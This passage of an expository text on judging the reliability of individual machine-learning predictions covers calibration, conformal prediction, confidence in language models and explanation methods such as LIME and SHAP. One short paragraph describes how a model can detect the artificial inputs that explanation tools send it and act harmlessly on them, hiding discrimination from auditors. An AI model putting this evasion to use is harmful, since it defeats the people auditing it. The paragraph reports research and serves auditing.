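| By type, inflated | 99% | 80% | No | 0.66 | 8,500 |

The doctor gains only when the score both separates the types of patient and gives the correct reliability for each. A score can be useful even if it misses most errors. The useful score here has an AUC of only 0.66 because 800 of the model's 1,500 errors are on common patients, and knowing a patient's type doesn't help her find those errors.

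Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, separate the two properties in a simulation. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an analyst sorts n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in the bin:

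ECE = Σ (cases in bin / n) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

One simulated model's confidence scores equaled its true chance of being correct, which was spread evenly from 0 to 1. The other model's scores were the same values compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1. Their calibration errors were 0.02 and 0.45, but both had an AUC of 0.82 because compressing the scores doesn't change their order.

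A hospital that wants to send the least certain tenth of its cases to a specialist only needs reliability estimates that rank its cases correctly. A doctor who has to compare the reliability estimate for a case with her own accuracy also needs the estimate to be calibrated.

Even a calibrated score that separates some patients can hide differences between others. *Beyond calibration* (2022) warns against mistaking such scores for the true probability in each case, and studies the "grouping loss", the loss from giving the same score to cases that differ. This loss shows up in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated reliability and the outcome (1 if the prediction was correct, 0 if not). Stating 85% for everyone gives 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Stating 90% for one type of patient and 65% for the other gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1175. The difference of 0.01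 is the loss from giving both types the same score.

The 65% could be an average over 1,000 patients on whom the model is right 85% of the time and 1,000 on whom it is right 45% of the time. A doctor who could tell the two groups apart would follow the model for the first group and get another 100 forecasts right. Analysts can detect part of the loss from treating such groups alike by checking whether error rates differ between subgroups with the same score, as *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) does for language models.

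### The model's own probability

The readmission model already gives a confidence for every patient. If p is the predicted probability of readmission, the confidence is p when the model predicts readmission and 1 − p when it doesn't. Neural networks that choose between classes usually end with a softmax, which turns their raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence.

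Such figures are often too high. To correct them, an analyst takes patients whom the model did not see in training, groups them by the model's confidence and counts how often it was right. If the model was right for about 80% of the patients in the group near 95% confidence, the screen can show 80% instead. Temperature scaling corrects the figures by dividing the log-odds by a single number, T, chosen to fit these patients. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes 91%. This keeps the patients in the same order of confidence, so it improves calibration but not discrimination.

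Calibrated risks give calibrated confidence, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 80% for half the patients and 20% for the other half, and correctly classifies 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its confidence is 80% for every patient, which matches its overall accuracy. Yet the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have an actual risk of 30%.

### Refitting the model

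A single fitted model doesn't show how much its prediction depended on the particular patients in its training data. One remedy is an ensemble, a set of models that an analyst trains separately, for example from different random starting points. Five networks might give one patient readmission probabilities of 58%, 59%, 60%, 61% and 62%, and another 30%, 35%, 55%, 85% and 95%. The average is 60% for both patients, but the wider spread for the second suggests that the prediction is less reliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites evidence that deep ensembles, which consist of several large networks, can match the state of the art in measuring uncertainty. They also multiply the computation needed for training.

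Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, propose a cheaper check for a model that someone has already trained. Their resampling uncertainty estimation builds on the bootstrap, a classic statistical method. For the bootstrap, an analyst draws n patients at random from the n training patients, so that some appear twice and others not at all, refits the model, and repeats this many times. Schulam and Saria skip the refitting by estimating where the weights would have ended up:

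1. For each training patient, compute the gradient, which gives the change in the model's error on that patient when each weight changes slightly.
2. Compute the Hessian H, a matrix that describes how sharply the total error curves around the fitted weights and therefore how firmly the data hold them in place.
3. Draw n patients with replacement and count how often each one appears.
4. Shift the fitted weights θ to θ* = θ − H⁻¹L(c − 1), where L holds the gradients and c the counts.
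5. Predict the new case with θ*, and repeat steps 3 to 5. The spread of the predictions is the uncertainty score.

The simplest possible model illustrates the shortcut. It predicts the same length of stay for everyone, which is the average for the training patients. If four training patients stayed 2, 4, 6 and 8 days, the prediction is 5. A draw that includes the first patient twice and leaves out the second has an average of (2 + 2 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 4.5. The formula gives the same result without refitting. It starts from 5, adds a quarter of the first patient's deviation (−3) for the extra copy, and subtracts a quarter of the second patient's deviation (−1) for the missing one, for a total of 5 − 0.75 + 0.25 = 4.5. For a neural network, the formula is only approximate.

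Schulam and Saria tested the method on eight standard datasets, with outcomes such as house prices, concrete strength and power-plant output. They called a prediction wrong if it missed by more than a tolerance, varied the tolerance, and used AUC to measure how well the uncertainty score identified the wrong predictions. Their method beat three alternatives on most datasets and at most tolerances. On the energy-efficiency data, it separated right from wrong predictions well at every tolerance. On the power-plant data, every method's AUC was below 0.56.

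These results bear on premise 2. If a model were equally reliable on every input, no score computed from the input could beat an AUC of one half except by luck. Reliability must therefore have varied on the energy data. On the power-plant data, it either varied little or varied in ways that all four methods missed. Premise 2 seems to be true of many models, but anyone relying on it has to check it for their own model and data.

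Schulam and Saria also compared their method with deep ensembles by turning both into probability forecasts and measuring how much probability each gave to the true values. The ensembles did better on all eight datasets, though only slightly on house prices, power output and wine quality. The ensembles' figures came from an earlier paper, so the comparison is rough.

All refitting methods miss errors caused by a pattern that runs through the whole dataset. Every random draw from the pneumonia records would include asthmatics who survived because of intensive care, so every refitted model would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the prediction is reliable.

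### Looking at similar patients

Another approach is to look directly at the training cases that resemble the new one. *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (Nicora, Rios and colleagues, 2022) combines two principles and demonstrates them on predictions of death in intensive care. The density principle concerns whether the training data contain cases like the new one, and the local fit principle concerns whether the model does well on the most similar cases.

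A prediction can pass one check and fail the other. The hospital may have thousands of records of elderly patients with heart failure, while their readmission depends mainly on whether someone looks after them at home, which the records don't show. Density is high, but the local fit is poor. Or the hospital may have only three patients with a rare disease, and the model was right about all three. The local fit is perfect, but three cases are weak evidence. Schulam and Saria show that their uncertainty score reflects both density and local fit. To get roughly the square of the score, multiply the model's squared error on each training case by that case's similarity to the new one, then add up the results.

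The trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, introduced, turns similarity into a single ratio. An analyst first removes the most isolated training cases of each class, since they may be outliers. The score for a new case is then

trust score = distance to the nearest case of any other class / distance to the nearest case of the predicted class

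Suppose the model predicts that a patient won't be readmitted. If the nearest patient in the training data who was readmitted is at distance 2, and the nearest who wasn't is at distance 5, the trust score is 2/5, or 0.4. A score below 1 means the nearest training case had the opposite outcome from the one the model predicted. The score is not a probability, so the doctor would also need to know how often the model was right at each score.

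Jiang and colleagues compared the trust score with the model's own confidence on five small datasets, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The trust score was consistently better at finding both correct and incorrect predictions, though its lead shrank as the model became more accurate. On larger image datasets, it was little or no better than the model's confidence. The hardest of these was CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of pictures. The network was right 70% of the time on it, and Jiang and colleagues call the trust score's result there essentially negative.

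"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" proves that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, a high trust score means that the model agrees with the best possible classifier. A prediction with a high score can still be wrong, because even the best classifier is often wrong when the inputs don't determine the outcome. If half of a group of similar patients come back for reasons that nobody recorded, no score can identify the half that the model gets wrong.

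### Too many inputs to have neighbours

Similar patients are hard to find when a model has many inputs. Suppose all inputs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and someone wants the 1% of patients who are closest to a new patient on every input. With one input, they need to search only 1% of its range. With ten inputs, they have to search 63% of the range of each. With 2,000, they have to search 99.8% of each range, so the "neighbours" can differ from the new patient in almost any way.

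One term in the error bound of Jiang and colleagues is n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training cases and D the number of inputs. Halving it takes 4 times as many cases when there is one input and about a million times as many when there are ten. The large number of inputs that makes a list of 2,000 weights unreadable therefore also makes it hard to say which patients are similar, so it is a problem for case-by-case explanations as well as global descriptions.

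The problem is less severe with real data. The doctor's inputs overlap heavily, so her patients vary in far fewer than 2,000 independent ways, and Jiang and colleagues show that the bound then depends on this smaller number. Analysts can also measure distance in a neural network's internal representation instead of the raw inputs. But they still have to choose how to measure distance, and that choice determines the reference class.

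Schulam and Saria measure similarity through the model itself, but their method is harder to use on large models because it relies on the Hessian, a matrix with one row and one column for each weight. For the doctor's model, the matrix has about four million entries, which a laptop can handle, but for a network with a million weights it has a trillion. Schulam and Saria suggest approximations that avoid storing the matrix.

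### Whether the elaborate methods do better

The model's own softmax probability takes almost no extra computation, so other methods are worth using only if they beat it. Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six sets of medical images, including colon tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Among the scores were ensembles, the trust score and several methods that approximate a probability distribution over the network's weights. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the softmax probability at finding wrong predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found the softmax probability best overall in a large comparison on image classification that covered more kinds of failure.

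This seems to conflict with the good reputation of ensembles, but Bernhardt and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A common test rejects the least certain cases and counts the errors among the rest. An ensemble usually makes fewer errors to begin with, so it does better on this test even if it is no better at identifying which predictions are wrong. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore measured only how well each score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones.

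Both comparisons used images, while the doctor works with a table of diagnoses and laboratory values. Still, a hospital would do well to start by calibrating the model's own probability, and to add another method only if that method detects more of the model's errors on the hospital's own records.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or a set of possible outcomes instead of a single number, along with a guarantee of how often the range will contain the truth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version, which works with any model. Suppose the hospital has a model that predicts the length of a stay in days and wants ranges that are right 90% of the time:

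1. Set aside 99 past patients whom the model did not see in training.
2. For each of them, compute how many days the prediction was off.
3. Sort these errors and take the one in position 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90 from the smallest. Say it is 3.2 days.
4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 3.2 days. A prediction of 6 days becomes a range from 2.8 to 9.2.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, though a bad model gets wide ranges. When step 3 gives a fraction, the analyst rounds up. With only eight patients, the position would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the range has to be infinite.

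For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, the analyst can replace the error with 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual outcome. If the 90th smallest value is 0.7, each new patient's set contains every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 30%. A patient with a predicted 20% chance of readmission gets the set "not readmitted". A patient with a 45% chance gets both outcomes, so the doctor can see that the model's prediction is inconclusive.

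The 90% guarantee is easy to misread because it is an average over all patients. If half the patients get sets containing both outcomes, those sets can't be wrong, so the sets with a single outcome need to be right only 80% of the time. Those are the cases in which the doctor might act on the prediction.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. Coverage of 95% for the common type and 70% for the rare type averages to 90% overall. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the ranges are wrong for every patient under 25 but right often enough for older patients to keep the average at the guaranteed level. They write that a patient with a bad prediction would hardly be comforted to know that someone else's accurate prediction balances it out.

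### Why coverage for every patient is impossible

Ideally, the range would have a 90% chance of containing the true value for each patient, whatever her inputs. Vovk and, separately, Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, any method that guarantees this for every possible population must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every point where inputs vary continuously.

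The reason is that when laboratory values are exact enough, the new patient's reference class contains no earlier patient with the same inputs. Outcomes might in principle change abruptly at exactly her values, and no amount of data about other patients can rule that out. A method that has to be right even in that case cannot exclude any outcome.

The theorem makes an exception for combinations of inputs that recur with positive probability. This exception rarely helps the doctor, even though many of her inputs are yes-or-no entries, because with 2,000 of them almost every patient's combination is new in practice.

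Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to get it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same tenth, they are only 5% of it. But the ranges become very wide, and the rule above needs at least 199 past patients to give a finite range, compared with 19 for 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once.

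Going beyond average coverage requires either a weaker guarantee than coverage for every patient or stronger assumptions about the data. If the hospital names the groups in advance, it can apply the 99-patient rule to the common and the rare type separately and get 90% coverage in each. Barber and colleagues construct a method for many groups at once, such as all patients within some distance of a given one, though the ranges may have to widen as the collection of groups becomes more complex. If outcomes change only gradually between similar patients, a method can approach the target coverage for each patient as it gets more data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes many recent attempts to improve on average coverage within these limits.

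These theorems mean that any reliability figure for a single patient depends on a choice of group or on an assumption about how patients resemble one another. They don't refute premise 3, which needs only an estimate that improves the doctor's decisions.

### When the patients change

All of these estimates come from past cases, so they can become wrong when new cases follow a different pattern, which researchers call distribution shift. Which estimates become wrong depends on what has changed. Suppose the share of rare-type patients rises from 20% to 50%. The model's overall accuracy falls from 85% to 77.5%, so the 85% estimate is now wrong, but the estimates of 90% for common-type patients and 65% for rare-type patients remain correct. Case-specific estimates therefore cope better with a change in the mix of patients, though they also become wrong if the model's accuracy changes within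 a type.

Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025) show in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* how large the problem can be for models much like the doctor's. They tested three logistic regressions from one children's hospital on later patients there and on patients in 47 other children's hospitals. The AUC measures how well a model ranks readmitted children above those who were not readmitted.

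| Model for | AUC, original hospital, 2016–2018 | AUC, original hospital, 2019 | Median AUC, 47 other hospitals, 2019 | Other hospitals with adequate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children without a recent stay | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 9 of 47 |
| Children with a recent stay | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 3 of 47 |
| Infants under six months | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 9 of 47 |

Most of the loss occurred at the original hospital, from one period to the next. The figures for 2016–2018 may overstate the models' performance, because the researchers fitted the models to data from those years. Each model had only four to seven inputs, so distribution shift affects small models too.

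The calibration results look even worse. The researchers tested the slope and intercept of each hospital's calibration plot. A slope below 1, for instance, means that the predicted risks are too extreme. Most hospitals failed this test, even though *Calibration*, an article on assessing predictive models in medicine, counts passing it as only weak calibration, the second of four increasingly strict levels. However, with about 16,000 discharges in a typical hospital, the test can also detect errors too small to matter to a doctor.

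A density check can warn the doctor about a patient unlike any in the training data, but it can't detect that outcomes have changed for patients who look the same, for example because the hospital has begun to arrange better care at home. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee in both situations, because the new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. The remedy is to recalibrate on new outcomes. For readmission within a month, those outcomes arrive at least a month late, so the doctor uses outdated figures in the meantime.

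### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers derive a confidence for its answers in three main ways.

One way to estimate a model's reliability on a single input is to ask it to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. Another is to use token probabilities, either those of the answer itself or the probability of the token "True" after asking the model whether its answer is true, a measure called P(True). A third is to ask the same question several times and take the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, the estimated confidence in that answer is 70%.

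Some methods combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a stated confidence with "0." and reads off the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit d counts as d/10 + 0.05, the middle of its range. If the digits 9, 8 and 5 have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the confidence is the weighted average 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. This keeps information that a single stated digit would lose.

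Asking a model the same question a hundred times seems to avoid the reference class problem, which remains for events that can't be repeated, such as a patient's discharge. *Position* (2026) uses repeated runs to define calibration on a single question: the model's stated confidence should match the share of its answers that are correct. Measuring that share requires knowing the correct answer. Agreement between runs can be measured without knowing it, so agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

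According to research reviewed in *Position*, language models often state too much confidence in their answers, and reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards good answers, can make their calibration worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters were simply asked for a percentage, they gave near-maximum confidence for more than 90% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, while the stated percentages did little better than chance. The activations therefore contained information about the models' errors that their stated confidence did not reflect.

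Token probabilities can also be very inaccurate estimates of reliability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Using the average probability of the answer's tokens as confidence gave a Brier score of 0.427, where lower is better. Asking the model to verify its answer and using the probability of "True" lowered the score to 0.360–0.370, depending on the prompt. Both methods did worse than stating 50% confidence for every answer, which would have scored 0.25.

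*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 50 questions from each of two hard tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence did better than agreement on another measure, based on the errors that remain after rejecting the least certain answers. With only 50 questions, none of these differences is conclusive. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the model got few answers right, and it gave a usable confidence for only three of the 50 questions, averaging 92%.

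These experiments used small models, and larger ones may do better. The results also depend on how researchers obtain the confidence figure, and they don't always report their method fully. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which examines how studies elicit confidence, notes a case where the description omits both the prompt and the position for the token score.

Further training can improve confidence estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests a training method called CalibSFT. With confidence taken from the digit probabilities, CalibSFT raised the AUC from 0.836 to 0.877 on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, it lowered the Brier score from 0.312, which is worse than stating 50% every time, to 0.228, which is slightly better. The paper also uses a version of the agreement method that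 averages the stated confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. With that method, training reduced the calibration error from 0.176 to 0.097 on familiar questions and from 0.305 to 0.182 on unfamiliar ones. Even after training, the error was almost twice as large on unfamiliar questions, where users have the least experience of their own to rely on.

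## Local explanations as evidence about reliability

A confidence score can show the doctor how often the model is right about patients like hers, but not why it made this prediction. If she has a local explanation instead, she has to judge from the reasons it gives how likely the prediction is to be correct, because it doesn't include a success rate.

Three of the best-known methods for producing local explanations are LIME, Shapley values and anchors. A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a film review is positive. In the review "This movie is not bad", only two words matter to it:

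| Words left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 |
| "not" only | 0.3 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.4 |

The model predicts "positive" when the probability is above 0.5, which happens only if both words are present.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in the paper that contains the flu example. It fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input:

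1. Describe the input in terms a person understands, such as which words are present.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random.
3. Run the large model on every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K words to the results, and show its weights to the user.

The fitting step minimises a weighted error plus a penalty for length:

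Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the large model, g is the small one, and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original x grows, and the width σ controls how quickly. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise.

Suppose each deleted word halves a version's weight, so the four versions of the review have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼. The best fit then gives "not" a weight of 0.5 and "bad" a weight of 0.3, with a constant of zero. For the full review this adds up to 0.8 instead of 0.9, because a sum of separate effects can't capture the combined effect of the two words. If all four versions counted equally, the weights for "not" and "bad" would be 0.35 and 0.15. The explanation therefore depends partly on σ, which the analyst chooses.

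To test whether explanations from LIME were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models that used at most ten words for any one text, so they knew which words each explanation should include. On average, the explanations included more than 90% of the words the models used.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a prediction among its inputs and called the result SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. With M inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

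φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The formula imagines revealing the inputs one by one and averages, over all possible orders, how much the output changes when i appears.

There are only two orders for the film review. Adding "not" lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.3 if it comes first and raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 if it comes second. The value of "not" is the average of these changes, −0.1 and +0.8, which is 0.35. The same calculation gives "bad" a value of 0.15. The two values add up to 0.5, the whole difference between 0.4 and 0.9.

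Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the values add up to the model's output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. LIME with its usual weighting can lack some of these properties, as the sum of 0.8 shows. But Lundberg and Lee also found a weighting that makes LIME's regression give exactly the Shapley values.

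The calculation is expensive, since 30 inputs already form more than a billion sets. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in general. Practical versions save time by assuming, for instance, that the inputs are independent. For a linear model with independent inputs, the formula shrinks to

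φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

In the doctor's model, this gives contributions to the log-odds. Suppose the weight on hospital stays in the past year is 0.3, the average patient had one stay and this patient had five. Her stays contribute 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 3.3. Unlike the weight, this contribution doesn't depend on the unit of measurement.

### Anchors

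An anchor is an if-then rule that holds the model's output in place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, require that

P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule) ≥ 0.95

where x is the case in question and z is a randomly altered version of it. They call this probability the rule's precision. For the film review, suppose that the altered versions keep or drop each remaining word with equal probability. The rule "contains 'not'" then has a precision of only 50%, and so does "contains 'bad'". The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" reaches 100%, so it is the anchor.

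The search begins with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising candidates and, for each one, queries the model on random inputs that satisfy the rule. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it returns the one with the greatest coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. In one experiment on loan data, the method produced the rule that the model predicts a bad loan if the credit score is 649 or less.

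Some anchors are very long. A model of incomes gave one man a 57% probability of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, sex, occupation and country. Almost any change to his data would have reversed the prediction. A long anchor can mean that a case is close to the model's dividing line, though here the 57% already shows that.

### Why explanations of one case can be short

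A logistic regression that sorts documents into two topics might have a weight for each of 20,000 words. A document with 150 different words has a count of zero for the other 19,850, so their weights add nothing to its score. A reader therefore has only 150 weights to look at, or six if the explanation lists just the six most important words. This is the main reason local explanations suit high-dimensional models.

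Shapley values compare a document with an average one, so even words absent from the document receive a value. A word with a weight of 2 and an average count of 0.01 gets −0.02 when it is absent, and thousands of such values can add up to a large total. An analyst can avoid this by comparing the document with an empty one.

Showing only the top six words can also mislead. Suppose those six together contribute +1.8 and the remaining 144 together contribute −1.5. The reader sees strong evidence for a prediction that the model barely makes. Adding a line for "all other words" would solve this.

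*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research finding that people can typically handle only four or five interacting variables. A short rule or list stays within that limit, but the full calculation for one patient usually exceeds it, even if most of her 2,000 inputs are zero.

### From reasons to correctness

In the flu example, the doctor judges the prediction by comparing the model's reasons with her own medical knowledge. This works only if the explanation is faithful to the model, the reader knows which reasons are good, and good reasons go together with correct predictions.

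People's knowledge is most useful for judging a model's explanation when the model makes a mistake they would recognise as absurd, such as treating the word "Posting" as evidence of atheism. It is harder for a doctor to say whether a slightly low sodium value should count for as much as two earlier hospital stays. She may also dislike a reason because it is new to her, even though the hospital hoped the model would find patterns doctors don't know.

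The LIME paper uses simulated users to test whether local explanations help people decide which predictions to trust. It labels a random 25% of the input features untrustworthy. The simulated users recognise these features perfectly and mistrust a prediction if it seems to depend on them. LIME helped them more than the alternatives did. But real users may not know which features are untrustworthy. The test also counts a prediction as trustworthy if it stays the same without those features, even if the prediction is wrong.

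A model can make a wrong prediction for a good reason. In another example from the LIME paper, an image classifier mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. Ribeiro and colleagues write that this explanation increases trust in the classifier because the mistake is reasonable. That may be a fair judgment of the classifier as a whole, but anyone who acted on this prediction would have been misled.

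The word "precision" can cause a similar confusion with anchors. It measures how often the model's output stays the same, not how often it is correct, but a doctor who reads "97% precision" could easily take it for the model's success rate. A model that predicts "not readmitted" for every patient has the empty rule as its anchor, with 100% precision and 100% coverage, however many patients come back.

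### The husky experiment

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were on photographs of a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

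| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible reason | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students learned how the classifier worked, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. No students saw a sound classifier either, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust one.

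The question also concerned the whole model, not any single prediction. A student who rejected every prediction that relied on the background would have been wrong about eight of the ten photographs. To find the two mistakes, she would have had to combine the reason LIME provided with something she noticed herself, such as that this husky, unlike most, is standing in snow.

### From single cases to the whole model

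Because one explanation can't show how a model behaves in general, Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a way to choose a few cases that together give a fair picture. The user decides how many explanations she is willing to read. The method then works as follows:

1. Explain every case in the dataset.
2. For each input, add up the sizes of its weights across all cases and take the square root. This is the input's importance.
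3. Choose the case whose explanation covers the most importance, then the case that adds the most importance not yet covered, and so on until the limit.

If one patient's explanation lists earlier stays and kidney failure, another's lists only earlier stays, and a third's lists chemotherapy drugs, a reader with time for two should see the first and the third, because together they cover every factor listed. Choosing explanations one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most coverage, always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

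The researchers tested the method on people recruited online, who had to choose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The original relied on words such as "Posting" and was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but only 57.3% accurate on religious websites. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many misleading words, was 88.6% accurate on the posts and 69.0% accurate on the websites. After seeing explanations for six posts, people usually chose the second version, even though it was less accurate on the held-out posts. They chose it more often when the method selected the six posts than when the posts were picked at random.

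*Anchors* uses a similar selection. For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be re-arrested, a single random anchor covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten well-chosen ones covered about half. Koriche and Bounia instead look for the small set of inputs that, on average over all cases, best determines the model's output. They prove that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal set in manageable time if the inputs are independent and the set is small. Finding the best set for a single case is intractable for neural networks, so in this respect a description of the whole model is easier to compute than a description of one case.

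### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one method's explanation and towards approval in another's. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. The model and prediction were the same, so this judgement depended entirely on the choice of method.

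The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets and several types of model, and found that the explanations often conflicted. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many of these methods answer different questions. Dividing a prediction among its inputs requires choices, such as what it means for an input to be absent. In the case of the duplicate entries for kidney failure, suppose the model gives the diagnosis a weight of 10 and the billing code a weight of −7, 10% of patients have the condition, and this patient is one of them. The two Shapley values add up to 2.7 either way, but they are 9 and −6.3 if the analyst fills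 in an absent entry with a random patient's value, and 1.35 each if she infers it from the entry that is present.

The first answer shows how the formula uses each entry, and the second shows how much information each entry provides in the existing records. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The checklist would help specialists, but a doctor who sees −6.3 next to a billing code may reject a prediction even though its reliability has not changed.

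Explanations can also be unstable, changing a lot after a small change in the input or the random sample. Krishna and colleagues cite several demonstrations of this. The LIME paper calls the method fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies have little weight. Drawing more copies also reduces the noise, but not the dependence on σ.

### Explanations that hide a biased model

Krishna and colleagues also cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model's owner can make both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. These methods query the model on altered inputs, which often don't resemble any real case. An owner can therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly when it detects an artificial input, so that the explanations list harmless reasons for discriminatory decisions.

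This matters most to a regulator auditing a company with something to hide. But a hospital explaining its own model can run into the same weakness by accident, because a model may behave oddly on unrealistic inputs, such as a patient with three stays in the last three months and none in the last year. An explanation built from such inputs can misrepresent how the model treats real patients.

### What attributions cannot show

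*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the values it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over some baseline cases. A method is linear if it treats each function by itself whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

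Suppose a model predicts the risk of a side effect from a drug's dose alone. The predicted risk is 30% at a patient's dose and averages 20% over the baseline. Completeness then requires the value assigned to the dose to be +10 points. This value is the same whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the predicted risk, so the doctor can't learn from it which way to adjust the dose.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this failure is general. For models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule for interpreting such values is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether it reacts to small changes in that input at all. The proof concerns the worst case, but the researchers also found failures on average in experiments on eight standard datasets. They mention a study of clinical trials in which near-zero Shapley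 values were taken to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured survival benefit, a conclusion that such values don't in general support.

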